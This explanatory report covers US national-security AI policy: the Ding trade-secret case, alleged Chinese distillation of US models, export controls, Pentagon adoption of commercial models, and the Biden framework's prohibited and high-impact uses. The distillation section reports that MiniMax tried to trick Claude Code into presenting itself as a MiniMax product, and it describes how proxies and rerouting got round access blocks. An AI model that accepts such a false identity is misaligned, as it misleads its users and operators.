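The most prominent recent prosecution was that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. He took thousands of pages of confidential information, including material on the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Some of the chip designs were meant to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia and give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

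In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the thefts were for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

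Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions, each of which carried a sentence of up to ten years. He sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

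Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, months before the memorandum was issued, but his case fits its warning about insiders. The case also shows how hard it can be to prove a foreign government's involvement in court. Section 3.2 is about "foreign intelligence threats", and on the evidence at trial Ding may not have been one. He may have been helping only companies, though his employer's secrets could have reached China either way.

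Some thieves have no link to a state. CSIS cited a 2022 breach of Nvidia in which criminals stole graphics-card designs, source code, and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees. A review of intelligence priorities aimed at foreign spies would do little about such criminals, although better security at the company would help against both.

### Copying a model through its answers

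By 2026 American officials were putting much of their public emphasis on distillation, which section 3.2 does not mention. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without ever obtaining that model's weights. The technique is common and often legitimate, for example when a company uses its own large model to train a smaller, cheaper one. American companies object when rivals use it on their models without permission.

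In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks on American AI, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The argument grew that summer when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

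In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their most detailed accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

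American developers restrict access from some countries, so the Chinese companies allegedly went through intermediaries. Some used a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. Others bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They spread requests over several routes, switched automatically when an American company blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers in case the company was deliberately making them worse. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

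The agencies made two larger claims that are harder to assess. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement to it. Billions of tokens would be a small share of the trillions on which developers typically train large models, but the agencies described companies copying reasoning, programming and the final stages of training, where a fairly small number of good examples can make a large difference. They also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. The intelligence behind that judgement is not public.

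The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Both came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so they cannot have helped train the original R1, although DeepSeek could have used them for later updates. The advisory has a stronger case for calling DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading. If DeepSeek relied heavily on American models' answers, that figure leaves out much of the cost of producing its training data.

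The agencies advised American companies to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also suggested sharing information with other developers and cloud companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Honest customers mistaken for distillers could get worse answers without knowing that the company suspected them.

Companies cannot detect every attempt to distill their models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, wrote that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but rivals can also buy records of conversations from third parties. He reported that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

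### Export controls

A rival needs powerful computers to run stolen weights on a large scale or to train a model on copied answers. The controls on advanced chips that Biden imposed in October 2022 therefore reduce what a rival can gain from theft. The memorandum did not change export rules, but in his speech Sullivan previewed a new approach to how American AI should spread around the world.

The Commerce Department issued that policy as its AI diffusion rule in January 2025. The rule extended the controls on chips and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It exempted published weights. In May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to take effect, Trump's officials announced that they would rescind the rule.

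In June 2026, the department restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, a broader control than one on copying the weights. Such a restriction would also stop foreigners from distilling a model directly. But Anthropic had to shut out its American customers as well, so this would be a very disruptive way to prevent distillation.

### Partnerships with companies

Sullivan had promised that agencies would give AI developers timely information on hackers and spies. Section 3.2 made it policy to provide such help "as necessary", but did not assign the job to an agency or set a deadline.

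NSPM-11 did both. In section 4(c), Trump gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation. The partners could share intelligence on threats, stage mock attacks on AI systems, and research security problems that companies could not solve alone. Agencies could also help protect data centres and vet companies' staff, which might catch an insider like Ding earlier. Trump suggested technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

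The September advisory gave companies some of this help publicly, before the deadline. Most of the rest would have to stay confidential, because companies do not want to disclose their weaknesses or agencies how they learned of a threat, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the partnerships prevent thefts.

Trump did not include the Commerce Department among the agencies he named, although its testing centre, CAISI, is the industry's main contact for evaluations. A developer may deal with the NSA about theft and with CAISI about testing, often over the same unreleased model. Trump told agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable".

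## Bringing frontier AI into military and intelligence work

American companies had built the world's best AI models, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were slow to use them. In his speech on the memorandum, Sullivan warned that the country could "have the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". Biden tried to speed up adoption through section 4.1 of the memorandum.

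In 2024 anyone could use a commercial AI model on the internet, but an intelligence agency that wanted one to summarise secret reports first needed a contract with the developer, which might never have sold anything to the government. Security officials then had to approve the model for a classified network. Such networks have no connection to the public internet, so the agency also needed computers inside the network powerful enough to run the model. Its analysts also had to know which tasks the model did well and when to distrust it.

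DefenseScoop's *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster* quotes Sullivan as saying that "entrepreneurial people" in the armed services had been doing some of this work on their own "in a patchwork way". He wanted the memorandum to send industry a clear "demand signal" and to stop agencies from adopting competing products for the same job.

### Buying from AI companies

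Biden gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence's office 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group had until 22 May 2025 to send written recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the main rulebook for federal purchases.

The published order required the group to find ways to buy AI faster while keeping checks on safety, and to propose objective measures of how safe and secure a system was. Agencies were to give more weight to technical ability when comparing bids. The process also had to be simple enough for companies "without experienced contracting teams" to compete. A young AI company with a better product than an established defence contractor may still lose the contract because nobody on its staff knows the rules.

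The working group could only advise. The council then had to "consider proposing" changes to the rulebook, which normally go through public comment. Even if everyone had met the deadlines, new rules would probably not have taken effect until late 2025 or later. The working group doesn't appear to have published any recommendations.

### Approval for classified systems

Before an agency runs software on a government network, an official has to accept the security risks by signing an authorisation to operate. Biden told agencies to take all appropriate steps to speed up the "responsible approval" of AI for national security systems, but he set no deadline or target. He asked the agencies' chief AI officers to consider how to align their approval policies, but did not require agencies to accept one another's approvals, so a model approved at the NSA could still have to start again at the CIA.

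The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to review their legal and privacy policies, and the Justice Department was to write guidance on the constitutional questions raised by intelligence agencies' use of AI. Clearer rules were supposed to encourage staff to use AI more. CSIS explained that officials in large bureaucracies often avoid a new tool because they fear breaking a regulation they don't know about.

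On the White House press call the day before the release, Patrick Tucker of the news site Defense One asked whether commercial models belonged in this work. By his account, Meredith Whittaker and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group, had warned in a new paper that these models often make things up and raise far too many false alarms. Developers also train some of them on personal data, including data bought from brokers. He said this put Americans at particular risk, because they produce more data for sale than people in China or Russia do.

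An official replied that agencies must accredit any national security system to make sure it is fit for its mission. The official added that the government was running pilots and experiments at this stage because any new technology brings problems. A colleague said these experiments would show which systems suited which missions. The first official also pointed to a presidential order and a proposed rule meant to keep adversaries from buying Americans' sensitive personal data.

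The answer about data addressed only part of the question, because stopping China from buying Americans' data does nothing about the data already in a model that an American agency uses. The memorandum did better by requiring the policy review to cover models trained on personal information traceable to specific Americans. The review also had to cover inaccurate outputs, but Biden left the agencies to decide what to do about both problems.

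The answer about errors was stronger, provided that accreditation tests whether a model is accurate enough for its task. Much of the process checks other things. The Pentagon's "Impact Levels", for example, certify that a cloud service can safely hold data of a given sensitivity, but a model running on a certified service can still invent a source in an intelligence report. Biden also wanted agencies to speed up the approval process that his officials were citing as a safeguard.

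### Staff, shared systems and allies

Six departments and groups of agencies, including the State Department and the Intelligence Community, had to revise their hiring policies to attract people with AI skills. The policies had to cover specialists in ethics and governance as well as engineers. Biden suggested speeding up security clearances and offering scholarships that students repay with government service. Agencies also had 120 days to identify training for their existing staff.

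Agencies were encouraged to share AI resources partly because of cost. Sullivan said general-purpose models were much more expensive to train and run than older, specialised tools, so agencies should pool their computing. The Pentagon and the intelligence director's office were to issue guidance that would let several agencies use the same models while controlling who saw sensitive data. They were also to arrange for agencies to warn one another when a contractor's AI system proved risky.

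The memorandum gave the Pentagon until 23 March 2025 to study whether the United States could develop and use AI jointly with selected allies. The Pentagon had to list possible partners and projects, and suggest how to test joint systems at the right classification level. If it completed the study, it has not made the results public. Trump did not order any such joint development in NSPM-11.

To keep this work consistent, Biden created the AI National Security Coordination Group, made up of the chief AI officers of 11 bodies, including the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA. The officers from the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office were to co-chair it. The group could develop common training, best practices and a faster process for buying and checking AI, and it was to set up a committee on recruiting specialists. But its members could only "consider ways to harmonize" their policies,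 and none could overrule another. Its first report, on shared systems, was due in October 2025 but has not appeared publicly.

### Commercial models reach the Pentagon

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each contract but did not promise to spend that much. The companies were to help build AI agents for a range of military tasks. Some staff could already use commercial models through Pentagon systems such as Maven, a platform for military data.

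The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set much more ambitious goals in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January, one of three memoranda that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. The strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), called for an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects, including:

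- experiments with new ways of fighting with, and against, AI;
- AI agents to help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes;
- GenAI.mil, a portal to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

Hegseth told CDAO to get the newest models to his staff within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that was not in a statute. He also wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model. In his view, the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Biden had also called for speed, but with safeguards.

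GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The same release announced that eight companies would provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised concerns in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) about misuse of these tools and about how little Congress and the public knew of what the Pentagon did with them.

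Use of the portal kept growing. In September, Graham (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had seen more than 2 million users in one week. These numbers measure how many people logged in, not whether the models improved their work. The Pentagon said in May that GenAI.mil had cut many tasks from months to days, but gave no examples. GenAI.mil was by then far larger than the pilots that Biden's officials had offered as reassurance in 2024.

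Getting approval for a new company's model was still slow. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini on the portal. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Grok joined the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but a dispute with the Pentagon kept Claude out. ChatGPT and Grok were both approved for sensitive but unclassified data. The delay does not prove that the 30-day goal is impossible, because updating a model already on the portal may be much quicker than adding a new supplier.

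Congress is another constraint, because the defence act for 2026 contains binding requirements that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, compares these requirements with Hegseth's 30-day rule.

### How much was due to the memorandum

The Pentagon would probably have bought and spread these models without the memorandum. CDAO awarded the 2025 contracts under purchasing powers it already had, so it did not need the changes that Biden's working group was supposed to recommend. Trump's appointees had also reached Sullivan's diagnosis on their own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has emphasised that the department had historically made too little use of AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. CDAO did not mention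 the memorandum when it announced the contracts, and Hegseth's strategy cites Trump's January 2025 order on AI instead, but this is weak evidence because Trump's officials had political reasons not to credit a Biden directive.

The memorandum had a clearer effect on the intelligence agencies. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, states that it advances the goals of both the memorandum and the framework. It requires the director to appoint a chief AI officer for the whole Intelligence Community, whose job is to set rules that speed up the use of AI.

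Even this work had begun before the memorandum. John Beieler, the office's chief AI officer, already led a council of his counterparts from across the Intelligence Community, as Federal News Network reported. In August 2024 he told The Washington Times (2024) that the directive was in progress, so the memorandum probably influenced a text the agencies would have written anyway. The office also issued guidance on acquiring and using foundation models in late November 2024, according to Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*. Biden had signed the memorandum only a month earlier, so officials had probably started on the guidance before he signed it.

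CSIS had warned against expecting too much. It praised the White House for identifying the right problems but noted that officials had long known about them and that agencies had struggled to make meaningful reforms. The warning proved sound, because Hegseth and Trump later had to issue orders addressing the same problems.

| Problem | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Hegseth's strategy, January 2026 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
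|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | Recommend changes to purchasing rules | Put quick access to new models among the main buying criteria | Review purchasing within 120 days |
| Approving and testing it | Speed up "responsible approval" | Accept approvals across the Pentagon; waive non-statutory rules | Write standard testing methods within 120 days |
| Finding and training staff | Revise hiring policies; identify training | Write hiring and training plans within 60 days | Use special pay powers; create a training curriculum |
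| Sharing AI and data | Issue guidance on shared systems | Open up data across the Pentagon | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies within 120 days |

In the published text of NSPM-11, Trump blamed "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations for slowing the adoption of AI. By then his own officials had been running the national security agencies for more than 16 months, and he was still ordering them to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff.

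## Which uses of AI the framework banned or restricted

Biden wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but within limits. The details are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which prohibits nine uses of AI. It requires safeguards for seven sensitive uses and for the use of AI in three kinds of decisions about federal employees. Unlisted uses can fall under the same safeguards if they meet a general test.

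### Which systems the rules covered

The framework covered AI that an agency used as a component of a national security system. All other federal AI came under OMB's civilian rules (M-24-10) or their successor. The law firm Covington explained in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the memorandum treated every intelligence agency as covered. The framework's stated scope is narrower, because even an intelligence agency's AI had to be part of a national security system.

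The rules applied only to the part of a system that used AI. If an agency added a tool for spotting vehicles to a database of satellite pictures, the rules covered the tool but not the database. They applied to AI already in use as well as to new purchases. They did not cover most research, controlled testing, or trials of a product just to decide whether to buy it. An agency could therefore try out emotion-detection software without breaking the ban on using it.

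Before the July 2024 letter from civil-liberties groups, people commenting on OMB's draft of M-24-10 in late 2023 had also warned that agencies might class systems as national security to escape the civilian rules. They feared that this would shield AI in policing and immigration. OMB answered in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that federal law limits which systems qualify and that the label brings strict cybersecurity requirements.

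The framework made relabelling less attractive, because its list of high-impact uses included many activities for which M-24-10 required safeguards. But Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center complained, in a collection of expert reactions published by Just Security, that outsiders still could not tell which rules applied to which programme.

### The nine prohibited uses

| Agencies could not use AI to | Limit on the ban |
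|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising rights such as free speech, association and assembly | Applies only if this is the sole basis |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Applies only if unlawful |
| Disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | Applies only if unlawful |
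| Detect, measure or infer a person's emotions from data about that person | Exception for a "lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting government staff |
| Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints | Applies only if biometric data are the sole source |
| Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff |
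| Make the final decision on a person's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the United States | None |
| Produce and circulate intelligence reports that rest solely on AI output | Allowed if readers get a sufficient warning |
| Remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | None |

Agencies could not get a waiver for a prohibited use, as Liang noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024). Department heads also had to add prohibited or high-impact categories to suit their missions "as needed". They had to publish these additions but could put secret ones in a classified annex.

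Some of the nine prohibitions were conditional. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* gave casualty estimates as an example of a prohibited use, but agencies could use AI for them if they met the testing and oversight requirements.

### Intent, "unlawfully" and "solely"

Each of the nine bans applies only when an agency uses AI "with the intent or purpose to" do what the list describes. Suppose an agency uses AI to choose travellers for extra questioning, and the system picks out Muslims far more often than other people. If nobody intended this, the ban on discrimination would probably not apply. The safeguards for high-impact uses would instead require the agency to look for the bias and reduce it.

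The framework told agencies to follow an American declaration on military AI that contained similar wording. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, objected to that wording. He argued in the Just Security collection that the question should be whether a technology may result in unlawful discrimination, regardless of intent.

The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination created no new legal limit, because they covered only acts done "unlawfully." An agency that unlawfully suppresses speech breaks the law with or without AI, and the framework's introduction to the list already prohibited agencies from using AI in ways that violate domestic or international law.

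Biden had earlier used stronger wording for one kind of spying. His *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) barred agencies from intercepting communications to suppress dissent, restrict a right to legal counsel, or disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race. These prohibitions do not include the word "unlawfully". The framework covered many more activities, but it let an agency argue that a particular burden on speech was lawful.

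The framework bans tracking people based "solely" on their exercise of their rights, so an agency could track a protester because of her politics if it also cited her foreign travel. Patel wrote that agencies can typically point to some factor besides speech to justify targeting someone. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) agreed, saying that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long got round similar restrictions by citing an additional reason, "however vague or unfounded".

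One reason for a qualification like this is that a public threat of violence is speech, and investigators need to be able to consider it along with other evidence. But a test of whether an agency would have tracked the person without the protected speech would have been harder to evade.

The word "solely" also weakens the ban on inferring personal traits from biometric data. Software that guessed someone's religion from a photograph alone would break the rule, but not if it also used the person's name. Similarly, if an analyst added one paragraph from other sources to a report that AI had otherwise written, the agency could argue that the report no longer needed a warning.

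### Conditions on casualty estimates and emotion detection

Before a strike, military planners estimate how many civilians it might harm, and a commander weighs that harm against the expected military gain. If an AI system fails to detect a family inside a building, the commander may approve a strike he would otherwise have refused. The framework's conditions closely follow the Pentagon's February 2020 ethical principles for AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reproduces those principles, which already called for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. The framework extended these conditions to other covered agencies, such as the CIA.

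The framework was stricter on emotion detection than the civilian rules. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) presumes that detecting "emotions, thought, impairment, or deception" affects people's rights, so agencies could do it with safeguards. The framework banned detecting emotions unless the agency had a lawful and justified reason. It gave staff health as an example, so an agency could propose other reasons. The ban also left out deception, so an agency could argue that it allowed an AI lie detector that did not measure emotions.

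### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear rule had no stated exception. It covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decision and to carrying it out, so it applied to the systems that would warn of an attack as well as those that transmit his orders. AI could still be used in these systems, for example to search sensor data for signs of a missile launch, provided that a person stayed in the loop for every critical action.

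The framework does not define "in the loop" or specify which actions are critical. Its wording about intent also leaves a gap, because officers might come to approve whatever a machine recommends without anyone intending to remove them from the decision.

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of American nuclear policy, had already committed to the same rule in nearly the same words. It presented the commitment as one of its protections against unintended escalation, and judged that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for "full deliberation". On that view, keeping a person involved would have little downside. The framework turned the commitment into a prohibition for all covered agencies, including the intelligence agencies that help warn of an attack.

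Congress adopted a similar policy in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act. It declares that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy is narrower than the framework's rule because it covers the execution of a decision but not the information behind it. It is also more durable, since a president cannot rescind a statute. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, also affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

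### The high-impact uses

The framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome of any of these activities:

- identifying or tracking people in real time, from biometric data alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
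- determining someone's immigration status or entry to the United States;
- the activities listed in an appendix to M-24-10, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration;
- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon;
- running malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, where it might behave unexpectedly, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure;
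- producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

The M-24-10 appendix added many uses to this list, including social media monitoring by police, predictions of who will commit crimes, and searches for a face in a crowd. But the framework's conditions largely excluded foreigners abroad. The appendix would usually not apply, for example, to an agency using AI to monitor the posts of a French citizen in Paris, though that use might be high-impact for another reason.

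OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* rescinded and replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, the same month that agencies had to start applying the safeguards for high-impact uses. The framework had allowed for successors to M-24-10 when it divided federal AI between the two sets of rules, but not when it cited the appendix. It therefore referred agencies to a list in a rescinded document for as long as it remained in effect.

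A use not on the list could still be high-impact if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or several other interests. M-24-10 used the same phrase. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this test. It probably covers an officer who searches a house mainly because an AI system gave its owner a high risk score, but probably not an analyst who reads an AI translation as one of a dozen sources for a decision.

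The test required AI's output to be "a" principal basis for a decision, and a decision can have more than one, so an agency could not avoid the test just by showing that it had also relied on something else. But the agency itself judged how much weight the output had carried. For the listed activities the test was easier to meet, since AI only had to influence the outcome significantly.

None of the three lists mentions tools that recommend military targets, although civil-liberties groups had asked for a ban or heavy restrictions on them. A tool that identified a particular person as a threat would probably be high-impact because of the risk to that person's safety. A tool that suggested buildings to bomb would have to meet the "principal basis" test, and any casualty estimates it produced would need testing and trained oversight.

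### Federal employees

A separate list covered three kinds of decision about federal employees, members of the armed forces and people with job offers from an agency: hiring, including pay and benefits; promotion, demotion and dismissal; and assessments of job performance or of physical or mental health. This list also had a general test, which covered other uses where AI was "a significant basis" for a decision with a serious effect on the person, a lower threshold than "a principal basis". These uses required all the safeguards for high-impact AI and some extra ones, such as telling employees when AI had contributed to a decision against them.

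### How the immigration rules fitted together

The framework's prohibited and high-impact lists both include immigration. For example, a national security system might compare asylum applications with intelligence records and give each applicant a risk score.

The framework banned the system from making the final determination, so it could not automatically reject everyone above a certain score or admit low-scoring applicants by itself.

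If an officer made each decision after reading the score, the agency could use the system. It would almost certainly count as high-impact, because the score would significantly influence the outcome. Before using it, the agency would have to test it, check it for bias and train the officers.

The ban probably would not apply to an officer who spends ten seconds on each file and always follows the score, because a human has formally made the final determination. Yet the applicants would fare much as they would under the automatic system. The framework addressed this risk only through the high-impact safeguards, which required agencies to reduce their staff's overreliance on AI.

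The ban still went further than the civilian rules in M-24-10. That memo listed "deciding" immigration and asylum status among the AI uses presumed to affect rights, so it was allowed with safeguards. Immigration systems outside national security remained under those rules.

### Why autonomous weapons had separate rules

In one sentence, the framework leaves autonomous weapons to Defense Department Directive 3000.09 and any successor or related policies. It gives no reason, but the Pentagon already had a specialised process for reviewing these weapons, updated in January 2023. In the 2023 order, Biden had also told the memorandum's drafters to take account of current efforts to govern AI in national security systems, though he did not name the directive.

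The Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, as some homing missiles do. Both kinds had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) noted that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where, when and how to use a weapon that would then choose its own targets, without manually controlling each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Pentagon's earlier policy. The framework's rule for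 nuclear decisions was therefore stricter than the government's rule for conventional weapons.

An autonomous weapon had to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, it needed the approval of the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces could put it into use, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy had to approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They checked, among other things, that:

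- testers had tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it;
- it would attack only within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions;
- its operators understood its limits and could deactivate it;
- lawyers had reviewed it under the law of war.

The deputy secretary of defence could waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Some weapons needed no review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base by shooting down incoming missiles. The directive did not apply to cyber weapons or mines.

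Human rights groups thought these rules were too loose. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objected that the Pentagon had never made clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment was. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) argued that the directive made it easier for the United States to keep developing such weapons. The government had defended the flexible wording in 2018, saying that the right amount of human judgment varies by weapon and situation.

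The directive also applied only to the Defense Department. It was unclear whether the framework's sentence extended the Pentagon's policies to an armed autonomous drone operated by the CIA or left such a drone uncovered. The policy still did not prohibit autonomous weapons as of March 2026, according to an updated *Defense Primer* (2026). Trump ordered a revision of the directive that June.

### Whether the lists changed what agencies did

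Much of the list of prohibited uses restated existing rules. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The nuclear rule came from the 2022 review, and the conditions on casualty estimates came from the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Patel and Toomey thought the prohibitions were too narrow to have much effect. Agencies do not appear to have publicly named any use of AI that they gave up because of the list. However, they did not have to publish their inventories of high-impact uses, so outsiders might not know.

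Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former adviser in Biden's White House, was more positive, writing in the Just Security collection that the memorandum and the framework went "a lot further" in protecting people than was strictly required. He was encouraged that the framework banned any uses at all, especially emotion detection, but he worried about the exceptions. Four of the bans also did more than repeat general law or earlier Pentagon policy: those on detecting emotions, inferring traits from biometric data, making final immigration decisions, and circulating AI-only reports without a warning.

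Even a rule that restates the law can affect an official's decisions, because officials can check a planned purchase more easily against a specific list than against all of constitutional law. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* made a similar point about the framework's repeal, objecting that NSPM-11 tells agencies to use AI consistently with constitutional rights but gives them little information on how to do so.

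There is also evidence that intelligence agencies respond to lists of this kind. In September 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the agencies had updated their policies and procedures to comply with Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence (PCLOB, 2025). The comparison is imperfect, because new procedures do not prove that spies behaved differently, and the framework gave the board no role in checking compliance.

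Some critics feared the lists would restrict too much. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists so that they did not "unduly" limit useful military applications. In June 2026 the White House said the memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". That suggests Trump's officials saw the rules as a real constraint, but they also had a political reason to say so.

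The high-impact list probably had more potential to change agencies' behaviour than the bans. An agency could comply with most of the bans without changing what it did, but the high-impact rules required it to examine every use of AI and do new work on the ones that qualified.

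## How the framework's safeguards, waivers and oversight worked

Suppose an intelligence agency with 20,000 employees wants to use an AI model to detect possible insider threats, such as staff who might leak secrets or sabotage its work. The model would run on the agency's classified network and examine what people download, print and search for, and when they enter the building. It would give each employee a risk score, and security officers would investigate those with the highest scores.

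This invented model would fall under both sets of safeguards in the White House text of the framework. It would be high-impact because it would help classify people as insider threats, which could lead to them losing their jobs. It would also count as affecting federal employees because a high score could influence a decision to dismiss someone.

The agency would first have to check the list of prohibited uses. For example, if the model also scanned emails for signs of anger, the agency would need a "lawful and justified reason" for detecting emotions.

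### Before the agency could use the model

From 22 April 2025, agencies had to follow minimum practices before using new or existing high-impact AI. The first was a written assessment of the system's purpose, benefits and risks. Our agency would have to show that the model suited the task better than the alternatives, such as having security officers review unusual downloads themselves. It would also have to work out how the model could fail. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency "should not" use the model.

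False alarms would be one of the main risks. Suppose ten of the 20,000 employees are real threats, and the model flags nine of them along with 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 200 innocent people, so fewer than one in 20 of those flagged would be a real threat. The model might still help officers decide whom to look at first, but the agency could hardly justify suspending everyone it flagged. The framework set no maximum error rate, so the agency would decide how many false alarms to accept.

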